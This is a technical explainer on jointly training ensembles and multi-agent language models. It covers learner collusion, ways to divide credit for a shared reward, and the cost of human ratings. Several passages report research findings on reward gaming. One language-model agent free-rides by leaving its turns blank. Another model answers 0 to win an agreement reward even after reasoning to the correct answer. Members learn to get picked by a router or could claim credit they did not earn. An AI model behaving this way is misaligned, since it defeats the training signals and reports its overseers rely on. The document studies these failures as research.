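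Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and two members predict 1.0 and 3.0. The average is too high by 1, so joint training lowers both predictions equally until they reach 0.0 and 2.0. The ensemble is now right, but the member that started with the right answer has lost it. Separate training would have left that member alone and moved the other to 1.0. (In a real network, changing one prediction also changes others, so the path is less tidy.)

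A developer can combine classifiers, which choose among several possible answers, by averaging the members' raw scores and then turning the result into probabilities, or by averaging the members' probabilities. The table shows how strongly training raises each member's score for the right answer when two members choose between two answers, using the formulas in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023).

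| Training method | Member that gives the right answer 0.90 | Member that gives it 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Joint, averaging scores | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Joint, averaging probabilities | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Training the members separately gives the mistaken member ten times as much correction as the one that is already nearly right. Training them together on their average score corrects both equally. Training them together on their average probability gives the nearly right member nine times as much correction as the mistaken one, because a small change in the mistaken member's score would hardly change its probability.

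Joint training does badly even when the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, which gives the members different corrections. Jeffares and colleagues point out that identical corrections, which earlier researchers blamed for the failure of joint training, therefore can't fully explain it.

### Testing for collusion

Jeffares and colleagues compared separate and joint training on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. They used eight network designs, with three to ten members per ensemble, and judged each ensemble by its members' averaged probabilities. Separate training gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.10 per cent of images correctly after separate training and 62.74 per cent after joint training. For five SqueezeNet networks, the figures were 56.25 and 42.69 per cent.

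They named the cause *learner collusion*, in which members trained on a joint score come to differ in ways that cancel out when their predictions are averaged. The term doesn't imply intent. To look for it, they ran three checks on small networks they had trained to predict numbers from four data sets, on subjects such as the weather and the popularity of Facebook posts.

They first measured the spread among the members' predictions. With joint training, it was often much larger than the ensemble's squared error, which means the members differed from one another far more than their average differed from the truth.

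They then looked for members whose predictions were always too high or always too low. Subtracting each member's constant offset leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but it removed about half of the spread in jointly trained ensembles, so that half can't have come from differences specific to particular examples.

Finally, they removed 20 to 60 per cent of the members at random. The error of jointly trained ensembles rose sharply, while the error of the others changed little, as one would expect if jointly trained members relied on one another to cancel their mistakes.

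Collusion didn't always hurt. On the Facebook data, the spread grew enormously but the error on new examples barely changed, apparently because one feature held nearly all the useful information and real variety among the members could add little. But in image classification, the gap between training and test performance was consistently larger after joint training.

### Between separate and joint training

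A developer can also mix the two objectives by minimising

average member error − β × spread

Setting β = 0 trains the members separately, and β = 1 trains them jointly. If one member is c above the right answer and another is c below it, the formula gives (1 − β) × c². Any β below 1 therefore penalizes members for drifting apart. At β = 1 the penalty disappears, and above 1 the members can lower the total without limit by moving further apart. In the experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, the spread stayed low for most values of β and rose sharply when β was close to 1.

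For squared error, this mixture is equivalent to *negative correlation learning*, which Liu and Yao published in 1999. It trains members individually but rewards each for making errors unlike the others'. Giving each member a target that compensates for the ensemble's current error has the same effect. Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and the ensemble predicts 1.2. At β = 0.75, each member's target is 0.8, as far below the right answer as the ensemble is above it. At β = 0.99, the target is −0.8, which is nine times as far below. This helps explain why the trouble starts so suddenly.

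Whether some joint training helps depends on the size of the members. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, trained 256 tiny networks to recognise items of clothing. The networks got 16.3 per cent wrong when trained separately and 10.3 per cent wrong with 95 per cent of the weight on the joint score, almost matching one large network with the same total number of parameters. None of the tiny networks could do the task well alone, so each had to handle part of it.

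With larger networks, the result reversed. The table gives the percentage of errors on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Weight on the joint score | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

In the jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member did well and the rest did badly. Webb and colleagues could usually tell which member would do well after three passes through the data. Once that member fitted the training examples, the joint error was low and the others had little left to learn from. Even a small weight on the members' own errors made the ensemble of 256 tiny networks more robust to losing members. With a weight of 1 per cent, it was as accurate as with pure joint training, and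 it stayed that accurate when more than half of its members were removed.

*Boosting* avoids simultaneous drift by training members one after another. Each new member learns to correct the errors of the existing ones, which no longer change. This has worked well for decades with simple models such as small decision trees. But if people rate the combined action, every new member would need a fresh round of ratings.

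Other methods start with separate training and add a bonus for disagreement among members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested such bonuses on about 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). The bonuses improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Penalizing disagreement was often harmless for large networks. The likely reason is that large networks are right and confident about most examples. If five members all give the right answer a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if some of them get worse.

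Abe and colleagues also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing network designs helped slightly, but using stronger members helped much more, even though stronger members made more similar predictions. In reinforcement learning, too, *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that too much difference between policies can make training unstable and waste experience.

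Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out randomly chosen members at each training step, so that no member could depend on the others. This reduced collusion, but each member trained on fewer examples and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit.

### A case where joint training works

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the explanation of why joint training fails. They note that moving members apart while keeping their average fixed raises the member error by exactly as much as it raises the spread, so the joint score does not improve. For example, the pair at 5.9 and −3.9 scores no better than the pair at 0.9 and 1.1.

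This fairly corrects the idea that joint training actively encourages spread. But the danger remains, because joint training doesn't pull the members at 5.9 and −3.9 back, as separate training would.

Their stronger evidence is an experiment in which a form of joint training succeeded. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of a listener's brain. A single recording is very noisy, so the network scored up to 100 recordings of the same sound, and training used the average of the scores. With 100 recordings, average accuracy across the 39 sounds was 64.1 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent when they averaged the recordings first. Training on single recordings and averaging the resulting probabilities gave only 11.3 per cent. Joint training was best in six of seven settings. The exception was a task with imagined digits, where joint training reached 41.8 per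 cent and averaging after training reached 52.6.

The "members" here were recordings that all passed through one network. If that network overrates a sound by the same amount on every recording, the average is too high by that amount, so constant offsets can't cancel. Such offsets made up about half of the spread in the earlier tests. The experiment therefore shows that joint training can work, but not that it is safe for members with separate weights.

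### From labels to ratings

The methods that limit collusion all need some measure of the members' individual errors. A developer can calculate these errors from a label, whatever the ensemble predicted, but not from a rating of the combined action.

A majority vote also has no useful gradient, because a small change in a member's probabilities rarely changes its vote. Webb and colleagues note that voting therefore rules out joint training by the usual gradient methods.

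A developer could get around this by having each member choose its vote at random from its own probabilities, then reinforcing each member's vote whenever the combined action gets a good rating. (CerealBar instead trained every member on the action the ensemble took.) A member that voted to turn right would then be reinforced for that vote when people praised the delivery robot for turning left. Over many ratings such accidents average out, leaving the effect of the member's vote on the result.

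That effect shrinks as the ensemble improves. Suppose left is the good turn and every other member votes left 90 per cent of the time. In an ensemble of five, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens 4.9 per cent of the time. In an ensemble of eleven, the other ten split evenly only 0.15 per cent of the time. A weak member in a good ensemble would have almost nothing to learn from, much like the neglected networks in the experiments of Webb and colleagues.

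Voting prevents errors from growing without limit, since no member can cast a vote of −3.9. But members can still depend on one another. Suppose there are three kinds of junction, and each of three members is always wrong at a different kind and right at the other two. Two members are right at every junction, so the vote is always right and the ensemble gets the same ratings as three perfect members would. But if either of the two members who are usually right at a junction makes a mistake there, that is enough to send the robot the wrong way.

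Ranking agents' joint behaviour has a similar weakness. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) points out that one agent's good actions and another's bad ones cancel out in the ranking.

### Language models that share one reward

Sharing a reward can encourage free-riding, in which one agent benefits from another's work. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes two agents whose answers go to a router, which shows the user the first agent's answer 80 per cent of the time. If only the first agent is right, both earn 0.8 on average. Learning the right answer would raise the second agent's reward only to 1.0.

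*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something like free-riding in a system of two agents. One agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem, the other carried out the steps, and both learned from whether the final answer was correct. During training, the second agent increasingly left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. Accuracy on 500 problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

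Both the shared reward and the training formula contributed to the problem. The formula favoured conversations with fewer turns, and an agent that contributes nothing tends to shorten the conversation. Correcting the formula reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome from a much larger experiment, which trained organisations of up to nine agents. In each, a "CEO" hires specialists and the agents coordinate on a message board. Every agent received the same credit for the group's result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, had trained only the coordinating agent, partly because they couldn't tell which of the other agents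 deserved credit.

All the agents in *Avalon-M1* use the same weights, so a habit of leaving the work to others could easily spread to the whole group and lower its score. But shared weights don't guarantee cooperation, because the two agents in the mathematics experiment also shared weights. The specialists also did different jobs, whereas members of a voting ensemble all answer the same question.

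Members could also become too similar. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small language model earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It eventually answered 0 to different science questions, even after working out the correct answer in its reasoning. All the attempts agreed, so it got the full reward. *JURY-RL* (2026) counters this by penalizing the majority answer when a check of that answer is inconclusive. People would presumably rate an ensemble badly if it always answered 0, so this is mainly a reason not to use agreement in place of ratings.

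Training members separately seems to preserve useful differences. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, divided 2,000 mathematics problems among 2 to 16 LoRA adapters and compared their vote with that of one adapter trained on all the problems. Both methods produced 160 answers per test problem. The separate adapters were more accurate in all 16 combinations of model and ensemble size. With a Llama model and 16 adapters, they got 57.0 per cent right, against 51.5 per cent for the single adapter.

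As the single adapter trained, its individual answers improved, but the correlation between their errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Its vote peaked at 58.5 per cent and then fell. Part of the separate adapters' advantage came from shorter training, since they beat a single adapter stopped equally early in only 10 of the 16 cases. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also found that policies with the same starting weights quickly diverged when they had separate data and updates. *POETS* (2026) warns that members sharing most of their network may become alike, and recommends a separate learning rate for the parts that differ.

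None of these experiments trains several language models on their voted answer and compares them with separately trained ones. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) leaves for future work whether training on a collective reward would make members' errors more or less alike. So the expectation that learner collusion would also appear in a voting ensemble trained on human ratings is an inference from supervised learning.

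A developer could test a jointly trained ensemble by removing two or three of its ten members at random and asking people to rate what the rest do. If the ratings fall much further than they do for a separately trained ensemble, the members have probably come to depend on one another's errors.

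## Can the credit for a shared rating be divided among the members?

The credit can be divided in several principled ways, but most depend on how people would have rated outputs the ensemble never produced. If an automatic check can supply these missing ratings, dividing the credit makes training less noisy. In three recent experiments with language models, dividing the credit raised scores by about 1.5 to 8 points over giving every member the same reward. If only people can judge the outputs, someone has to supply the missing ratings first.

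These methods give each member counterfactual credit for its vote or draft, based on what would have happened without it or with a different one.

### Removing one member

Suppose three members vote between two answers, one correct and one wrong. A correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the votes tie or nobody votes, a coin flip decides the result, which is then worth ½ on average.

A member's *leave-one-out credit* is the value of the ensemble's result minus the value of the result without that member. It is a form of difference rewards, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 2001. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes difference rewards as replacing one agent's action with a fixed default. In a vote, the default can be abstaining.

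If two members are correct and one is wrong, the vote succeeds. Removing either correct member leaves a tie, so each correct member gets a credit of ½. The wrong member gets 0 because the vote still succeeds without it.

Under leave-one-out credit, a wrong member gets no blame if the other two outvote it. If all three are correct, none gets any credit, because the vote would still have succeeded with any one of them removed, so a useful backup gets the same credit as a useless member.

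### Comparing a vote with the member's usual vote

Wolpert and Tumer also proposed a measure called *aristocrat utility*. As Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *COSAC*, it holds the other members' actions fixed and averages the result over all the actions a member might have taken, weighted by that member's probability of taking each one. The member's credit is the actual result minus that average.

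Suppose each of the three members votes for the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. If two members disagree, the third member's vote decides the result, which is therefore 0.7 on average. The third member earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for a correct vote and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 for a wrong one. If the other two agree, its credit is 0 however it votes.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, brought this comparison to neural networks. It trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the team's result for each action one member could take while the others' actions stay the same. Unlike removing a member, this works for a team that can't run with one missing.

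The critic has a lot to learn, because ten members with five actions each can combine them in almost ten million ways. Deshmukh and colleagues give this growth in the number of combinations as a reason to avoid critics in large teams. Voting is easier because the developer knows the voting rule, so the critic only has to predict the value of the five actions the vote can produce.

### Averaging over every order of joining

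The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each member credit equal to the change in value it causes by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Three members can join in six orders. Take a correct member when one of the others is correct and the other is wrong:

- In two orders it joins first and raises the value from ½ to 1.
- In one order it joins second, after the other correct member, and changes nothing.
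- In one order it joins second, after the wrong member, and raises the value from 0 to ½.
- In two orders it joins last, breaks a tie and raises the value from ½ to 1.

For each right member, the changes over the six orders add up to 2½, so its credit is 5/12. The wrong member lowers the value by ½ in the four orders where it joins first or second and changes nothing when it joins last. Its changes add up to −2, so its credit is −1/3. The three credits add up to ½, which is how much better the vote did than a coin flip.

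If all three are correct, the first member to join raises the value by ½ and the others add nothing. Each member joins first in a third of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/6.

| Votes | Member | Leave-one-out | Against its usual vote | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three correct | Each | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two correct, one wrong | Correct | 1/2 | 0.3 | 5/12 |
| | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
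| One correct, two wrong | Correct | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| | Wrong | −1/2 | −0.7 | −5/12 |
| All three wrong | Each | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |

Only the Shapley value gives an outvoted member credit for being correct. It also has a strong claim to fairness, because its shares add up to the total, members that contribute equally get equal shares, and a member that never makes a difference gets nothing.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) base a training scheme for teams of language models on these properties, though they haven't tested it. They argue that a member that duplicates another's work would earn almost nothing. That is true of leave-one-out credit, but under the Shapley value two members with identical work split its value equally, because each joins before the other in half of the orders.

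### What dividing the credit changes in training

Dividing the credit often leaves each member's expected gradient unchanged. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong prove this for any method that takes the ensemble's reward and subtracts a number that doesn't depend on the member's own output. The subtraction shifts the reward equally for every output the member might have produced, so it favours none of them. Leave-one-out credit and COMA's comparison both have this form, so they can help only by reducing noise in the gradient estimate.

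In the voting example, the other two members agree 58 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. When they agree, this member's vote does not change the result. A shared reward still pushes the member towards or away from whatever it voted for, while leave-one-out correctly assigns it zero credit.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the variance of the corrections is 0.048 with a shared reward (after subtracting the average reward), 0.025 with COMA's comparison and 0.014 with leave-one-out credit. Leave-one-out credit therefore gives equally precise corrections with about 30 per cent as many scored votes as a shared reward, or about 23 per cent as many when there are nine members.

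COMA's comparison is noisier than simply removing the member because a member's rarer votes cause larger corrections. When the other two members disagree, COMA subtracts 0.7 and leave-one-out subtracts 0.5, but the best number to subtract is 0.3. With 0.3 subtracted, a correct vote has a credit of 0.7 and moves the member's internal score by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A wrong vote has a credit of −0.3 and moves the score by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the same direction, so no noise remains in this case. Ben-Gal and Tong give the general formula for the best number to subtract.

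The Shapley value changes what a member learns on average if absent members are removed from the vote. When the other two members are both correct, voting correctly instead of wrongly raises a member's Shapley credit by ½, even though the vote is correct either way. When the other two disagree with each other, it raises the credit by 5/6.

Suppose a member has room to learn only one of two kinds of junction. The other members always disagree with each other at the first kind and are always correct at the second, which is twice as common. Learning the second kind does not improve the ensemble, yet it adds 2 × ½ = 1 to the member's Shapley credit, compared with 5/6 for the first kind, where the member's vote matters.

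This distortion also has a benefit, because it rewards members for being correct even when the others would have compensated for their errors. Mixing some separate training into joint training has a similar effect. Leave-one-out credit and COMA train members only for the ensemble's score, so, like joint training, they don't keep members from depending on one another.

### The judgements that nobody made

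In the voting example, exactly one of the two answers was assumed to be correct, so the value of one revealed the value of the other, but a person's rating of one action doesn't reveal the value of the alternative. Suppose two members of the delivery robot's ensemble vote left, the third votes right, and a person rates the left turn as bad. Without one of the two members who voted left, the vote would be tied and a coin flip would decide. That member's leave-one-out credit is half the difference between the value of turning left and the value of turning right. The credit is 0 if turning right is also bad and −½ if it is good, and we can't tell which from the rating of the left turn.

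The same problem arises whenever the ensemble has only one rating to go on. If removing a member leaves the action unchanged, its credit is zero. If removing it changes the action, nobody has rated the new action. So a single rating is enough to calculate leave-one-out credit only when the credit is zero. (Importance weighting can draw on ratings from other occasions, but only for actions that the ensemble sometimes takes.)

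The Shapley value requires more information, because it depends on the value of every group of members. M members form 2^M groups, including the empty one, so three members form 8 groups and ten form 1,024. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) deals with the same exponential growth when dividing credit among one agent's successive actions, and estimates the values from a sample of groups.

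How many new judgements this takes depends on how the ensemble combines its members. If ten members vote among five actions, each of the 1,024 possible groups of members leads to one of those actions or to a tie between some of them, so five ratings would be enough. But with those ratings, the developer could score each member's vote directly and would hardly need to divide the credit.

If a language model merges the members' drafts into one reply, each of the 1,023 groups with at least one member could produce a different text. At a dollar or more per human judgement, exact Shapley credit for one prompt would cost over a thousand dollars. Sampling random orders of joining is cheaper, but each order takes nine new replies besides the full ensemble's, so 100 orders would take 900 judgements and still cost at least $900.

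A reward model can score all these replies at very little cost, but its errors then affect the credit. Subtracting the score without a member from the score with it cancels any error that affects both replies equally, but not an error caused by the member's own contribution. If the reward model overrates lists by 0.5 and one member's draft adds a list to the merged reply, that member gets 0.5 in credit for something people don't value.

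Ben-Gal and Tong's proof suggests that leave-one-out credit would be safer if the developer kept the human rating for the output that people saw and used the reward model only to score the output produced without the member. If the members work separately, that second output doesn't depend on what the member did, so errors in its score can add noise but can't train the member to exploit the reward model. Shapley credit doesn't have this protection, because most of the scores it uses are for unrated groups that may include the member.

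### Language models that do the same job

Most research on dividing credit among language models concerns teams whose members have different roles. Two experiments use groups that are closer to an ensemble, because all the members answer the same question.

In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiment, several copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, and a router chose which answer to use. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the member whose answer the router picks teaches members to get picked. With a router that picks the first of two members 80 per cent of the time, the first member earns 0.8 on average when both are correct. Without it, users would still have received a correct answer, and the other member would have earned that 0.8.

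They instead calculated each member's credit by removing that member from the router's choices. With nine members, learning was faster than with a shared reward, and training tolerated twice the learning rate. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.000075). With three members, they found no difference between the methods. This fits the idea that credit mainly removes noise, since a larger group adds more noise to each member's reward.

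In the other experiment, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, had three models answer logic questions separately and combined their answers by vote. To find a member's credit, they removed its answer and counted the votes again. The models didn't have to generate any new text, and the new result could be checked immediately against the answer key.

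Accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, rose from 37.02 per cent before training to 43.47 per cent with a shared reward, and to 45.01 per cent with leave-one-out credit. The shared reward achieved about four fifths of the improvement seen with leave-one-out credit. A later version of the paper tests only a team with two different roles, and cautions that small differences should be treated carefully because its results come from single runs.

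One of the paper's two ways of turning credit into corrections has a serious gap. This method divides the ensemble's reward in proportion to each member's positive credit. When the vote is wrong, removing a member can't make the result worse, so no member has positive credit and none gets a correction. When the vote is correct and unanimous, all the credits are zero, so again none gets a correction. The members would learn only from correct votes that were close enough for removing one member to change the result.

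The answer key also makes this an unusually easy case. A developer with the same data could score each member's own answer against the key and train the members separately.

### Teams whose members have different roles

When members have different roles, such as writing a plan and searching a database, there may be no common standard for scoring their separate outputs. Dividing the credit is then more useful than it is in a vote, where every member attempts the same answer.

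*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for a planner that gives subtasks to workers with search tools, with one language model playing all the roles. SHARP's reward combines the team's success, each worker's credit and a bonus for valid tool use. The paper describes the credit as Shapley-based, but its formula computes leave-one-out credit, comparing the full run with the same run minus one worker. The planner gets a share of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part of the reward never penalises it for calling a harmful worker.

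SHARP averaged 32.56 on four tests of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best method that gave all roles the same reward. On one of the tests, adding credit for the planner alone raised accuracy from 47.00 to 47.60, adding credit for the workers alone raised it to 48.00, and the full method reached 50.76.

After training, 12.96 per cent of the calls to workers had positive credit, 4.40 per cent had negative credit, and the rest, over 80 per cent, had none. Some of these calls with no credit were probably useless, but others may have found something that another worker also found, and leave-one-out credit is zero in both cases.

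Removing a member from a team of this kind also distorts the credit, because the other members read its work. Chen and colleagues show that deleting a message puts the later members in a situation they wouldn't normally meet. The resulting error, which more data doesn't reduce, shifts the credit of every message the member might have written by the same amount. This leaves the order of those messages correct but makes credits hard to compare between members.

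Their own method, C3, replaces the message and runs the rest of the team again:

1. Run the team and record everything that its members read, including the results of any tools.
2. Return to the point where one member wrote a message and have it write several alternatives.
3. Let the later members finish the task with each alternative, several times over.
4. Credit each alternative with its average result minus the average result of the others.

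C3's credits were tested against a reference ranking, made by rerunning each alternative another 16 times and averaging the results. C3's ranking from four reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A critic like COMA's, trained on the same data, reached 0.29. Two references of 16 reruns each had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 came close to the best score available.

C3 also trained a more accurate team. One member planned the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carried it out. Accuracy on 500 problems was 82.8 per cent with C3, against 74.5 per cent when the team was trained with a shared reward and 69.3 per cent when it was trained with a critic. All three methods used eight scored runs per problem, but C3 divided them into two plans with four solutions each.

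The credits became much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and checked whether the opening member's alternatives ranked in the same order in both halves. The correlation was 0.64 for two members, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The noise grew somewhat, but reliability fell mainly because the opening message hardly affected the outcome in the longest chain.

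A member of a large ensemble could have the same problem. Suppose people rate replies as good or bad, about half are good, and one member's better draft would raise that share by 5 percentage points. People would have to rate about 800 replies made with the original draft and 800 made with the better one for the measured difference to be twice its standard error.

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid extra scoring. In their teams, the members act in a fixed order and can see what earlier members did. Their method, COSAC, fits the rewards the team has already earned with a sum of numbers, one for each action of each member. A member's credit is the number for its action minus the average over the actions it might have taken. COSAC also adds the action's effect on later members, which it estimates by having them generate further actions without scoring the results.

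When the team trained on science questions that it answered by consensus, COSAC's regret (the reward the team missed while learning) was 17 per cent lower than that of the best other method without a critic. On Python programming, its regret was 61 per cent lower than with a shared reward.

COSAC needs few ratings, which would suit human feedback, but a sum describes a vote poorly. If three members vote at random, the best-fitting sum makes a correct vote worth ½ more than a wrong one, whatever the other members did. It predicts 1.25 when all three are correct, although the maximum is 1. The sum also fails completely when the reward depends only on whether two members chose differently, since neither choice is good in itself. Deshmukh and colleagues handle that case by adding terms for pairs of actions.

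The fit also needs several rated outputs for the same situation. With ten members and five possible actions, it requires estimating 50 numbers, and rating the five actions themselves would be simpler.

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Members | How it finds the credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Gal and Tong | Same job, with a router | Removes a member from the choices | Faster than shared reward with nine members, no difference with three |
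| Li and colleagues | Same job, with a vote | Counts the votes without a member | 45.01%, against 43.47% with shared reward |
| SHARP | Planner and workers | Removes a worker from the run | 32.56, against 30.81 for the best rival |
| C3 (Chen and colleagues) | Planner and solver | Replaces a message and reruns the rest | 82.8%, against 74.5% with shared reward |
| COSAC (Deshmukh and colleagues) | Fixed order | Fits a sum to past rewards | Regret 17% and 61% lower than rivals |

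All these experiments scored the results automatically, so none had to deal with inconsistent human judgements or with outputs that were too expensive to have judged.

### Incentives to take the credit

Dividing credit fairly can also give members the wrong incentive. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves this for intellectual work such as software or scientific results. In the paper's model, a creator can produce a result in several ways, some of which rely more on other people's work.

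Some rules for dividing credit distribute the whole value of the result, give nothing to people who could never contribute, and give no extra credit for overlapping contributions. The Shapley value is one such rule. Under any of these rules, the credit can depend only on how the creator actually produced the result, not on the better ways that were available.

Suppose the model that merges an ensemble's drafts can either write its own reply, worth 0.1, or pass on a member's draft, worth 1. The fair rule, which gives all the credit to the reply's author, would give the merging model 0.1 for its own reply and nothing for passing on the draft, so it would have an incentive to choose the worse reply. Splitting the value equally between the merging model and the draft's author would give the merging model 0.05 for its own reply and 0.5 for the draft, so it would choose the better one. A shared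 reward is noisy, but it aligns every model's incentive with the quality of the final reply.

The proof assumes that an extra contributor never lowers the value of the result. A wrong vote can lower it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover voting ensembles. The theorem applies best to a member that decides how much of the others' work to use.

Members could also assess one another. The later version of the paper by Li and colleagues tests this with two models, each of which scores its own contribution and its partner's. The model with the higher combined score gets a larger reward when the team succeeds and a larger penalty when it fails, so a model that scores itself highly also risks a larger penalty. Neither this method nor leave-one-out credit was consistently better across the tests.

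This method would work with human ratings, because a person only has to judge the final output. But a member can gain by claiming credit whenever it expects the team to succeed, whether or not it helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models might exploit such scores.

### Training only one member

A developer can avoid dividing the credit by freezing every member but one. The developer can then train that member on the whole reward, since no other member is changing. Kimi K2.5's coordinator and the Amazon chatbot's selector both learned this way.

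Freezing the members suits a team with a coordinator, which can learn which members to query and which to rely on. But a coordinator that only chooses among the frozen members' proposals can't fix a mistake they would all make, such as turning the wrong way at a junction.

A voting ensemble has no coordinator, but its members could take turns learning while the rest stay frozen. Li and colleagues prove that this can't make the team worse if each update is small enough relative to the improvement it brings, although practical training methods only approximate the proof's conditions. Freezing the others doesn't make a member's vote decisive more often, so most ratings would still give it little to learn from. With ten members, each would learn in only one round out of ten, whereas training every member on the combined action uses each rating ten times.

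## Is it better to ask people about the members separately?

Rating each member's output separately solves the credit problem, because each member learns from judgements of what it proposed. But it takes more human work, and it misses faults that appear only when the system combines the outputs. A developer can save much of that work by asking for separate ratings only where the members' proposals differ. For ensembles of reward models, disagreement has been a less reliable guide to what people should judge.

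### What separate ratings cost

With five members, people have to give five ratings for each prompt instead of one. If they compare the proposals in pairs, they have to make ten comparisons (5 × 4 / 2), or 45 with ten members.

The burden depends on what people are judging. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, so ten comparisons would take less than a minute. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assumed that comparing two summaries takes five minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work, and ten comparisons for each of 100,000 prompts would take about forty years.

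An ensemble doesn't necessarily learn more per rating when people rate its members separately. The worst-case bounds for learning from expert advice give the same guarantee per decision whether people rate all five of the robot's possible actions in 10,000 situations or one action in each of 50,000. But with separate ratings, the ensemble doesn't have to act at random. Separate ratings also work for long replies, where importance weighting fails.

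When members agree, people have less to rate, because identical proposals need only one rating. Suppose each of five members independently chooses among five actions, proposing the best action 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four actions 5 per cent of the time. On average they make 1.9 different proposals, so people give about two ratings instead of five. With text, agreement reduces the number of ratings only when replies end in a short answer that people can judge by itself.

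### When only one action can happen

A robot at a junction can turn only one way. People could rate the turns it didn't take, but they would be judging a guess about what would have happened. In a simulator, the developer can return to the junction and let each member continue from there. On a real street, the nearest substitute is to put a different member in charge of each delivery. Traffic and weather differ between deliveries, so a fair comparison of the members requires many deliveries.

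Another option is to ask the person for the right action instead of a rating. A single correction such as "You should have turned right" gives every member a target, and at a junction it takes no longer than pressing "bad". But it doesn't show whether another turn would have been nearly as good. For text, the person would have to write a better reply, which is much slower than judging one.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. Several kinds worked about as well as comparisons in simulated driving and robot tasks. But software generated all the feedback, using policies already expert at the task. It kept only corrections that improved on the original behaviour, so people's corrections would be less dependable.

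### Faults that no member has alone

Suppose a delivery robot can carry two parcels, and three members vote on whether to load each of parcels A, B and C. One member wants to load A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. A person rating these plans separately would approve each one, because it stays within the robot's limit. But each parcel gets two of the three votes, so the robot loads all three parcels and is overloaded.

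Text has the same problem. Two drafts may each recommend a different painkiller that is safe on its own, and the merged reply may recommend taking both, even though they are dangerous together. So people have to judge some combined outputs even if they also rate every member.

### Asking where the policies differ

If two policies propose the same action, its rating counts equally for both, so any difference between their average ratings comes from situations where they propose different actions. Suppose they choose the same turn at nine junctions out of ten, and one policy is better at 60 per cent of the rest. If people compare the policies only at junctions where they differ, the better policy's lead reaches twice its standard error after about 100 comparisons. If the junctions are chosen at random, it takes about 1,000 comparisons, about 900 of which show two identical turns.

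If an ensemble's combined output is always one of its five members' proposals, a developer could have people rate that output for 1,000 prompts and the other four proposals for only the 200 most contested prompts. That takes 1,800 ratings, instead of the 5,000 needed to rate every proposal for every prompt.

This works for ranking the members, but training them also requires ratings where they agree, because they may all be making the same mistake. Members can also differ without any of them being wrong. If two routes are equally good, two policies can keep choosing different ones indefinitely, and people will learn nothing useful from rating their choices.

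### Choosing questions with reward models

An ensemble of reward models can also help choose which outputs people compare. Christiano and colleagues drew many pairs of clips, had each reward model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance.

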